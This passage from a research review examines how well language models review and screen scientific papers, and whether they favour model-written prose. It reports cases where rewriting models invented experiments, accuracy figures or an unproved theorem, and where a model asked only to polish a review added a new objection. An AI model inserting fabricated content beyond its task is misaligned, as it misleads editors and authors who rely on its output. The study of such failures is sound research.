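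The word "solely" excludes most of the systems described so far, because a person makes the final decision. But in 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a triage score might count if editors nearly always followed it. The flags used at the "la Caixa" Foundation probably would not count, because experts check every one and often overrule the models.

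CRANE's rejections had no such check. UK law has diverged from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the rights to be told about them, to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. Losing one of CRANE's small grants may not affect a researcher significantly enough to trigger those rights. Even if it does, neither law requires a funder to publish its screener's error rate.

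## Do models judge quality as expert reviewers do?

Publishers and funders rarely have to disclose how often their screeners are wrong, so most evidence on accuracy comes from researchers who compare models with human reviewers. Some studies test whether a model can write a useful critique of a paper, while others test whether it can tell better papers from worse ones, as triage requires.

A model can write useful criticisms of papers without being able to rank them, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model finds five real flaws in each of 100 papers. Every author gets useful comments, but an editor who must reject 40 of the papers learns almost nothing, because the editor needs to know which flaws are fatal and which of the sound papers matter. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page of an AI reviewing tool, criticises earlier research for checking only whether models' scores and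 verdicts match people's, since this doesn't show whether the models' criticisms are useful.

### King and Worthington's experiment

The strongest evidence that models write good critiques comes from King and Worthington. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews of these manuscripts between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review as high or very high quality.

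Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but no tools. In the other, it received a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, chosen because it comes from a different company, OpenAI. According to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to each paper. It then compared the two reviews overall and in each of those areas, and scored them from 0 to 10. Because a model's choice can depend on which text comes first, every comparison ran in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

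The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter. GPT-5.5 had seen only the reviews at this stage. When King and Worthington also gave it the manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

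Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair, and chose the model's review 26 times out of 30. With so few judgments, their true rate of preference could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

The AI reviews also contained fewer errors. In the condition without tools, 57 of 1,039 checks of the model's claims found a mistake (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). The AI reviews cited no invented sources. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the check would miss many false statements about other research. It also couldn't test a reviewer's opinion that a question was unimportant.

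GPT-5.5 might have preferred the AI reviews simply because they read like its own writing. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. The AI reviews kept their lead, according to Turner, and did so among pairs of similar length as well.

This makes a simple preference for model-like prose an unlikely explanation. But rewriting a review changes only how its points are presented. If GPT-5.5 ranks reviews that comment on every section above those that make a single decisive objection, a human review of the second kind would lose in either style. The editors' choices are better evidence on this point, although there are far fewer of them.

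Erz collects several objections to the study. Few of the papers were qualitative, a model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last is the most serious, because the editors hadn't read the manuscripts either. They could see whether a review was specific and constructive, but couldn't easily tell whether its main objection was right. The check for incorrect claims partly addresses this problem. King and Worthington also say that more evidence would be needed to extend their results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, though the findings are hardly favorable to it.

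The main limitation for screening is that every comparison was between two reviews of the same paper. The model never had to choose the best of the 124 papers, and the experiment didn't measure agreement with editors' decisions or whether the papers later improved.

### Two comparisons at medical journals

Two other studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about critiques. Rajakumar and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, with those of human reviewers. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT's.

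Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the reverse at a cardiology journal. They took 40 manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected by the journal, and the 77 human reviews from the first round. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 41 more reviews in "deep research" mode, in which the model can search for sources and work for several minutes before it answers. Two experienced editors scored all the reviews from 0 to 2 on seven qualities without knowing who or what had written them.

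The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the models did significantly better on five qualities: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and the clarity of the recommendation. By their own figures, the models' advantage in understanding the manuscript also met the same 5% threshold for significance. Only politeness showed no clear difference.

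Before the scoring, two investigators put every review into the same template and removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points and formulaic openings. King and Worthington had done the opposite, making human reviews look like a model's, but the AI reviews were judged better in both studies. Zancanaro and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may still have recognised some of the AI reviews.

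The cardiology study compared the models with an ordinary sample of human reviews, which is a lower standard than rapidPeer's. The study also had only two judges and didn't measure how much they agreed.

### Newer models or different tests?

The results may conflict because models have improved. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which were already old when the study appeared. On manuscripts from three ophthalmology journals, human reviewers scored 2.81 out of 3 for critical analysis, compared with 1.71 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Gemini. GPT-4o brought up "novelty" in three quarters of its reviews, often by drawing on a limitation already acknowledged in the manuscript.

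However, models from the same period did well in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, which compared five models, including GPT-4o, with human reviewers of submissions to the *BMJ*. On a five-point scale for identifying strengths and weaknesses, the models averaged 4.12 and the human reviewers 2.70. These preliminary results cover only five manuscripts, and one editor did the rating.

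| Comparison | Manuscripts | Models | Better critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshirfar and colleagues | 300 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 | Human reviewers |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 | ChatGPT | Human reviewers |
| Alahdab and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models, on several measures |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Models |
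| King and Worthington | 124 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Model |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies defined a good review. Moshirfar and colleagues gave higher marks for detail only to reviews that cited line numbers. Neither model cited any, and both averaged exactly 1.00 out of 3. Alahdab and colleagues used a scale that rewards constructive comments and advice on writing, which models produce readily. The instructions also differed. Moshirfar and colleagues used a two-sentence prompt, while King and Worthington gave their model either full reviewer guidelines or a specially written prompt.

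The software around a model also matters. *CMU Paper Reviewer* reports that 95.5% of its tool's criticisms held up (a measure called precision), compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two other public AI reviewers. The tool's developers made the benchmark used for this comparison. Their tool made fewer than five criticisms per paper, while the other two made 11 and 19, so part of its advantage probably comes from leaving out doubtful points.

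Newer models probably explain much of the improvement, but none of the five comparisons in the table can show how much, because the papers, prompts and judges changed along with the models. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same papers and prompts, and have the same experts judge the results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the most demanding judges: 45 scientists who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Judged as a whole, GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

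This result is less one-sided than King and Worthington's, and it differs on errors. King and Worthington tested a newer model, and their check could find only mistakes that the manuscript itself exposed, whereas a scientist in the field can also recognise a criticism that is consistent with the manuscript but wrong about the science. The human standard differed too, and the best of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single one. On either set of results, though, a good model now writes critiques at least comparable to those of strong human reviewers.

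### Agreement with an editor's decisions

Choosing between papers requires deciding how much each strength or flaw matters, which is difficult even for systems that write good critiques. Biswas and colleagues list this difficulty as one of the AAAI system's weaknesses, although its survey results were favourable.

In the cardiology study, Zancanaro and colleagues counted a recommendation to reject as a vote against publication and any other recommendation as a vote in favour, then compared the votes with the journal's final decisions. The models matched the decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), where a coin toss would match about half. The majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 papers on which they did not tie (71.9%).

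Zancanaro and colleagues' sample is too small to support their conclusion that the models are "non-inferior" to people at this task. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with the models being anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse than people to 17 points better.

The study suggests triage as a possible use, for which the false rejection rate is more informative than overall agreement. The models recommended rejecting 5 of the 20 papers that the journal accepted (25%), so the journal would have lost those 5 if it had let the models reject papers on their own. The human majority would have rejected 2 of 16 (12.5%), but the difference could easily be chance.

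The models' recommendations agreed with individual human reviewers' 87% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other 80% of the time. The editor's decision differed from the models' recommendations about a third of the time, and from the human reviewers' about as often. The editor was probably also considering other factors, such as the paper's importance or how well the authors revised it. Even a model that imitates reviewers very well would not reproduce those decisions.

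### Scores at ICLR 2026

A journal needs scores, not just yes-or-no verdicts, to rank submissions. Baumann and colleagues used reviewing agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude to score 60 randomly chosen papers from ICLR 2026. The correlation between the AI and human scores was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AI reviewers agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.49.

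The figure of 0.15 appears to come from these 60 papers. If so, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.4. The figure is still low, and noise in the human scores can't fully explain why. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.586, so a judge who perfectly tracked what those scores had in common would have a correlation of about 0.77 with either committee's average and roughly 0.5 with a single reviewer's score.

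The higher figure between the AI reviewers shows that their scores consistently reflect something in the papers, but mostly not what human reviewers reward.

The models also scored papers higher than human reviewers did. GPT-5.1's average score was 7.3 and Claude's was 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues also used a much larger sample of 8,015 papers, each with at least one human review and at least one that a detector had classified as fully AI-generated. They tested how well the average score from each kind of review predicted whether ICLR accepted the paper, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

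The human averages had an AUC of 0.822 and the AI averages 0.710, so the human averages put such a pair in the wrong order about 18% of the time and the AI averages about 29%.

Suppose a conference accepts 30% of its papers, and scores follow a bell curve among both the accepted and the rejected papers. If the conference discarded the 40% of papers with the lowest human scores, which have an AUC of 0.822, it would lose about 11% of the papers it would otherwise have accepted. It would lose about 20% if it used the AI scores, and 40% if it discarded papers at random.

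### Why the human lead may be smaller than it looks

These AUC figures compare the human scores with decisions that those scores helped to produce. If three reviewers rate a paper highly and the area chair accepts it for that reason, their scores "predict" the acceptance whether or not the paper is good.

The generated reviews influenced the decisions too, because reviewers had submitted them as their own, but probably less than the human reviews did. Only about a fifth of all ICLR reviews were fully generated, so most papers in the sample probably had more human reviews than generated ones. Area chairs also knew which reviews the detectors had flagged, and some may have given those less weight. Both factors would raise the AUC of the human scores relative to the AI scores, even if human and AI reviewers judged papers equally well.

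Averaging more human reviews would also make the human scores less noisy. The figures don't measure what a well-designed screener could do, because the generated reviews came from whatever models and prompts individual reviewers used, and some reviewers may have chosen the score themselves.

The NeurIPS experiment gives a rough idea of how well human scores predict decisions they did not influence. If scores follow a bell curve and a committee accepts its highest-scoring papers, another committee's average scores would predict its decisions with an AUC of about 0.79. Real committees don't follow scores exactly, so the true figure would be lower. The conferences differ, but this suggests that the 0.822 is partly due to human scores influencing the decisions.

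In the cardiology study, the circularity favoured only the human reviewers, because the editor had read their reports and not the models', so the models' near-equal result is more impressive than it looks. The low correlation at ICLR isn't affected by this problem, since Baumann and colleagues compared the scores directly, without using the decisions.

### Recognising the weakest papers

A triage tool that can't rank the best papers correctly can still be useful if it reliably finds the worst. Older models were particularly poor at this. In the ophthalmology study, GPT-4o and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2% of the manuscripts, while the human reviewers rejected 73%. Moshirfar and colleagues also had two raters score how favourable each set of comments was, from −2 to 2. Human comments averaged 0.24 for papers that the editor accepted and −1.05 for those the editor rejected. GPT-4o's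 comments averaged −0.06 and −0.02, so their tone didn't help identify the papers that the editor rejected.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5-mini one example paper for each possible score, chosen because every human reviewer had given it that score. The model then rated 1,441 papers from two AI conferences. Its ratings were close to human reviewers' for strong papers but too high for weak ones.

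Part of this pattern may be statistical. Some papers with very low human scores drew unusually harsh reviewers, and any independent judge would tend to rate those papers higher. The same effect would pull the model's ratings of top papers below the human ones. If the model is also lenient in general, the two effects would roughly cancel for strong papers and add up for weak ones. Whatever the cause, a fixed pass mark would let through many of the papers that triage is supposed to stop.

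*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) asked small, openly available models to guess whether each of 200 published papers came from a journal in the top, second, third or bottom quarter of a ranking. The best result was 35% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing. The best settings put 78% of papers within one quarter of the right answer, but answering "second quarter" every time would have scored 75%. In the trial that selected those settings, the model didn't correctly identify any paper from the bottom quarter. A journal's rank is also a poor measure of an individual paper's quality, so even a perfect judge of quality would have made many mistakes.

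More capable models did better on a simpler task. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 research abstracts. The models' scores for overall quality agreed moderately well with those of human experts and more closely with one another, and showed little leniency. Agreement fell sharply on the more subjective criteria, where a selective journal most needs help. An abstract also leaves out most of the evidence a reviewer would use to judge whether the work is sound.

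The ranking evidence comes from models that were current in late 2025 or earlier, so today's models may rank papers considerably better than these figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these studies, wrote critiques but did not rank anything.

None of the studies compares models' scores with what later happened to the papers. Replication would be a good test of soundness, but it wouldn't measure importance, and researchers replicate only a small share of published work. Citation counts are easier to collect, but they partly reflect the original reviewers' mistakes, because acceptance at a leading venue itself attracts readers. Either test would need papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the model had already learned which papers became well known.

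## Do models favour prose that reads like a model's? Controlled tests

AI reviewers of ICLR papers reward something that human reviewers mostly don't, and one possibility is the prose. This would matter because many authors now use a language model to edit or write their text.

### Three explanations for a higher score

Suppose an author has a model rewrite a paper, and an AI reviewer's score rises from 5 to 5.5. The AI reviewer may be biased towards model-like prose (self-preference). It may favour polished writing in general, as many human reviewers do. Or the rewrite may have made the argument easier to follow, so the higher score could be correct, at least at a journal that values clarity.

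The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. To do that, researchers could have experts score both versions without knowing which is which, then test how well the experts understood the paper.

| Explanation | Do experts also score the rewrite higher? | Do experts understand it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | No | No |
| Shared taste for polish | Yes | No |
| Clearer argument | Yes | Yes |

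In practice, more than one cause will contribute to the rewrite's higher score. If the model scored the rewrite 0.5 points above the original and the experts scored it 0.2 points above, the 0.3-point difference would be a fair estimate of the model's bias. Some studies have compared models' preferences with people's, but they didn't test understanding, so their results don't show whether models and people both like polish or both respond to clearer argument.

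A model's self-preference may be limited to its own text or extend to text by any model. If it is limited, authors gain only by using the same model as the journal, and they may not know which one that is. Otherwise, any popular model will help them. To find out which, researchers have several models write texts and then have the same models judge them all.

Differences in quality complicate every such test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may often choose its own answers because they are better, and counting wins alone can't distinguish that from bias.

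### Familiarity and self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew attention to the problem and proposed a cause. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then judged the summaries in pairs, and tended to favour their own. When two models each prefer their own summary of the same article, they can't both be right, so this suggests bias even without human ratings. The preference was strongest against summaries written by people, but no human judged those pairs, so the same argument doesn't apply.

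The proposed cause was self-recognition, meaning that a model favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to get better or worse at this, the models' self-preference rose or fell accordingly. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

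Familiarity is the main rival explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and text whose words get high probabilities has low perplexity. According to the survey of research in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that models score low-perplexity text higher, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so it could favour its own writing without recognising it. Familiarity could also produce a broader preference for model-written text, since models trained on similar data probably assign high probabilities to similar phrasing.

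More recent tests suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs each judge found most probable. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on a coding test, though only 1.03 on a health test. The coding figure was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference when the preference was harmful.

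*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges scored identical texts differently depending on whether a label attributed them to the judge or to another author. But a screener reading an anonymous manuscript gets no such label, and two studies in Żatuchin's survey found that models could not consistently recognise their own text.

The narrow preference may also be smaller than the early studies implied. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four of the best-known studies and tested how often an unsure judge would have made the same choices anyway. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Żatuchin also cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine were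 biased against them.

Style accounts for part of the remaining self-preference. In another study that Żatuchin cites, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, but a similar precaution did not change the result of King and Worthington's comparison of reviews.

### A broad taste for model-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with people's. It used human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose between the human and the generated description of each item. The prompts asked them to choose an item rather than judge the writing. For papers, the models used the abstracts to decide which of two papers would be more appropriate for a literature review.

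The models chose items described by a model more often than people did in five of the six comparisons:

| Item | Writer | Models chose the generated version | People chose the generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

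For products, people and models disagreed about which description was better. For papers, people liked GPT-4's abstracts too, so part of the models' preference could reflect a shared taste or better abstracts. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of self-preference here, though a rough one. Only six people judged each kind of item, and they were hired research assistants, not specialists in the papers' fields. An earlier report of the study, also called *AI-AI Bias* (2024), described the result for papers as inconclusive because models might simply write better abstracts. GPT-4 also wrote its abstracts from the full paper instead of rephrasing the existing ones, so the two versions may have mentioned different findings.

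Some models usually picked whichever description they saw first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's results towards 50%. It would be more likely to hide a preference for generated text than to create one.

Żatuchin reanalysed the data to test whether models favoured their own writing, choosing their own abstracts over human ones more often than they chose other models' abstracts. The analysis adjusted for how well each model wrote and how often each judge chose generated text. The models chose their own abstracts 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films together, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and an advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up.

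The preference in this experiment was therefore broad. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The answer affects that company's business, but the calculation uses public data, so others can check it. A more important limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Whole papers written by a model

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested complete papers rather than abstracts. For each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions, the team used DeepSeek models to write another paper on the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the ideas for the generated papers, then reviewed both sets. It scored the generated paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%, and the rest were ties.

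The generated papers scored only 0.28 points higher on average, at 6.21 out of 10 compared with 5.94 for the human papers. But many papers scored close to the pass mark of 6, so 78% of the generated papers passed, compared with only 49% of the human ones. GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also gave the generated papers higher average scores on three of the topics, which again suggests a broad preference for generated papers.

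But the generated papers had no real experiments. Running experiments would have taken too long, so the researchers had the model predict the results. Predicted results can fit a paper's argument more neatly than real ones often do, so DeepSeek-R1 may have preferred these papers for their evidence rather than their familiar prose. Preferring papers about research that nobody had done would still be a serious failure in a screener, but it wouldn't be a bias about style.

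To find out whether people agreed, Li and colleagues gave assessors the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the generated papers led by about 0.8 points. Two assessors judged each pair. Of the 30 judgments, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the generated one and three were ties. A majority of this size could easily arise by chance. Six of the 13 assessors had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study.

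Choosing the largest gaps also exaggerates the disagreement, because those are the pairs in which DeepSeek-R1 was most likely to have overrated the generated paper. But the researchers removed the figures and appendices from the human papers so that assessors couldn't guess who wrote them, which may have made those papers look worse. It seems safe to conclude that people didn't share the model's preference in the pairs where it was strongest, but they didn't assess the other 85.

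Another test in the same study better isolates the effect of the prose. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with the aim of leaving their content unchanged. When 40% of the text had been rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the whole gap between human and generated papers. They report no human scores for the rephrased versions, so some of the gain may reflect a real improvement in readability.

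### How much a rewrite can gain

Baumann and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting on the same 60 ICLR papers that their AI reviewers had scored. Across 24 combinations of settings and models, one automated rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the three reviewing models raised more scores than it lowered.

GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to reward the rewrites more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with a narrow self-preference. But they didn't test rewrites by Claude, so GPT reviewers may just respond more strongly to any rewrite.

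Suppose a conference's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and papers pass if they score at least one standard deviation above the mean. About 16% of papers pass. A gain of 0.45 points from rewriting is 0.3 standard deviations, so a rewritten paper only has to start 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 24% of papers start at or above that level, so rewriting increases an author's chance of passing by about half.

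If the conference has a fixed number of places, a paper that gets in because it was rewritten takes another paper's place. If half of the authors rewrite their papers and the conference still accepts 15.9% overall, the pass mark rises to about 1.16 standard deviations above the original mean. The conference then accepts about 19.5% of the rewritten papers and 12.3% of the others, although the research in the two groups is equally good. If every author rewrites, each has the same chance of acceptance as if none had, but an author who then stops rewriting has a lower chance.

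The gain wasn't purely stylistic, although this calculation treats it that way. Most edits concerned wording. On balance, they added words of caution, such as "may" and "suggests", and words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". But when Baumann and colleagues inspected five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found invented content in some. One had a new section reporting accuracy figures from an experiment that never took place. Another had a new theorem without a proof.

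Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from false evidence. The five papers all had large gains, so invented results may be rarer in the rest, but the average probably still overstates the effect of style alone. For an editor, a screener that can't recognise made-up results is a more serious problem than one that favours certain words.

Keeping a rewrite purely stylistic is hard, even when nobody is trying to raise a score. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a model that was asked only to polish a human review but added a new technical objection about bias in an estimate. An honest author who asks for better English could likewise get an extra claim. A test of style therefore needs a check that both versions of a paper make the same claims.

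### Confident wording and current models

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far with recent models. In this paired test, models scored two versions of a submission that differed in one feature. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, in several ways. One pair of versions differed in how closely the English resembled a native speaker's, and the other in how confidently the paper stated its claims.

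The instructions ruled out grammatical mistakes and changes to the content. Automated checks found that 57% to 80% of the sentences they matched were identical to the originals, depending on the version. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately.

The models praised the presentation of versions in native-like English more often, but gave them almost the same overall scores as the other versions. This is how a reviewer should behave at a journal where the research matters more than the writing.

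Confident wording affected the scores of all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. With a pass mark of 4.5, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Some of these decisions changed only because a model's score for the same text varies between runs. The difference between the two percentages, about 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for GPT-5.5, is therefore a better measure of the effect of wording.

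The models seem to penalise caution more than they reward confidence. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the original papers. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and one other model scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

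Given these findings, the hedging words added in Baumann and colleagues' rewrites probably didn't raise the scores. The emphatic wording, reorganised text and invented content are likelier causes.

A lower score for cautious wording could be partly correct. When authors write that their results "appear to show" something, a reader may reasonably infer that they have doubts about the evidence. But a careful reviewer would judge the data and proofs directly, and these were the same in both versions. A screener that marks down caution gives authors a reason to overstate their findings.

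A model had written both versions in each pair that Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared, so their study didn't directly test whether models favour model-written text. Their comparison of the rewrites with the original papers comes closest. If current models strongly favoured such text, most of them should have scored the confident rewrites above the originals. Four of the six didn't score them significantly higher, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to the same family as the model that did the rewriting. This is only weak evidence against a broad preference, because most of the sentences hadn't changed and many of the originals had probably already been written or edited with a language model.

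Instructions can give a screener a bias that it otherwise lacks. When the researchers told the AI reviewers to give substantial weight to style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other. This shows that the test can detect a bias about English. An editor who adds a line about good writing to a screening prompt may therefore disadvantage authors who write in a second language.

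Human reviewers may be no fairer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems less native. A journal that replaced such reviewers with a well-instructed model might treat writers whose English seems less native better. Nobody has yet given experts the confident and cautious versions of the 504 papers, so we don't know whether they would penalise caution as much as the models did.

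### Results from medicine and hiring

Some recent tests outside peer review do find narrow self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. To allow for differences in quality, it compared each model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of that answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. The models also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Telling them who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, which is hard to explain if self-recognition is the main cause.

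In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin found a similar preference among judges that never scored their own output. They favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

These effects may be clearer than in Laurito and colleagues' experiment because a model's answer to a medical question contains claims that the model treats as true. It may rank the answer highly simply because it rates those claims as correct. This would matter less for a manuscript in which a person supplied the argument and a model only edited the wording. It could matter a good deal for a paper written entirely by a model, because a related model screening the paper might rate the same ideas highly.

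Job applications are a closer parallel to grant applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested models on résumés. According to an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when content quality was controlled. The abstract puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 88% for the main models.

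Those figures aren't directly comparable with a gain of 0.45 points on a paper, but the effect on résumés looks much larger. This may be because a résumé contains little besides claims about the applicant, while a paper also has methods, data and proofs for a model to assess. If so, the preference would do more harm in a first sift based on abstracts or short project summaries than in a review of the full text.

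## Does the preference appear in real decisions?

In the controlled tests, an AI reviewer scored papers higher after a model rewrote them. At a real conference, papers also differ in quality, and a person usually chooses the score even when a model helped write the review. A preference for model-like prose could disappear under those conditions, or larger differences between the papers could hide it.

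### An apparent bonus for LLM-assisted papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looks for the preference in over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and ICML in 2025. The ICLR data are the most useful because ICLR keeps rejected papers public. Nearly all the NeurIPS and ICML papers with available reviews had been accepted.

Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to find texts that a model had helped to write. Some words are much more common in model output than in human writing, so the method can estimate the share of a text, α, that came from a model. They called a text LLM-assisted if α exceeded 15%. By that standard, 3% of the ICLR pairs included an LLM-assisted paper and 22.5% included an LLM-assisted review. Only 685 of the 74,414 pairs had both.

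They then fitted a regression that predicts the score a review gives a paper:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + subject area + error

P is 1 if the paper is LLM-assisted and 0 if it isn't, and R is defined the same way for the review. The product P × R is 1 only if both are LLM-assisted, so its coefficient, β₃, measures any effect of that combination beyond the separate effects of P and R.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate |
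|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Score a human review gives a human paper in the baseline subject area | 5.15 |
| β₁ | Change if the paper is LLM-assisted and the review is human | −0.96 |
| β₂ | Change if the review is LLM-assisted and the paper is human | +0.25 |
| β₃ | Extra change if both are LLM-assisted | +0.38 |

LLM-assisted reviews added 0.25 points to the scores of papers written without an LLM and 0.63 points to those of LLM-assisted papers. The difference of 0.38 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.53) looks like favouritism. LLM-assisted papers still scored lower than the others, whether or not the reviewer used an LLM.

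If polished prose raised scores by the same amount in human and model reviews, β₃ would be zero. This interaction term therefore measures self-preference and excludes any preference that models share with people.

### Reviews of the same paper

The regression controls for a paper's subject area but not for its quality. If the LLM-assisted papers that drew LLM-assisted reviews were better than the rest, β₃ would be too high.

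To avoid this problem, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and one LLM-assisted review, and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average LLM-assisted score. The difference averaged 0.34 points for the 405 LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 for the others. This comparison reduced the apparent extra leniency of LLM-assisted reviews toward LLM-assisted papers from 0.38 points to 0.10 (p = 0.058).

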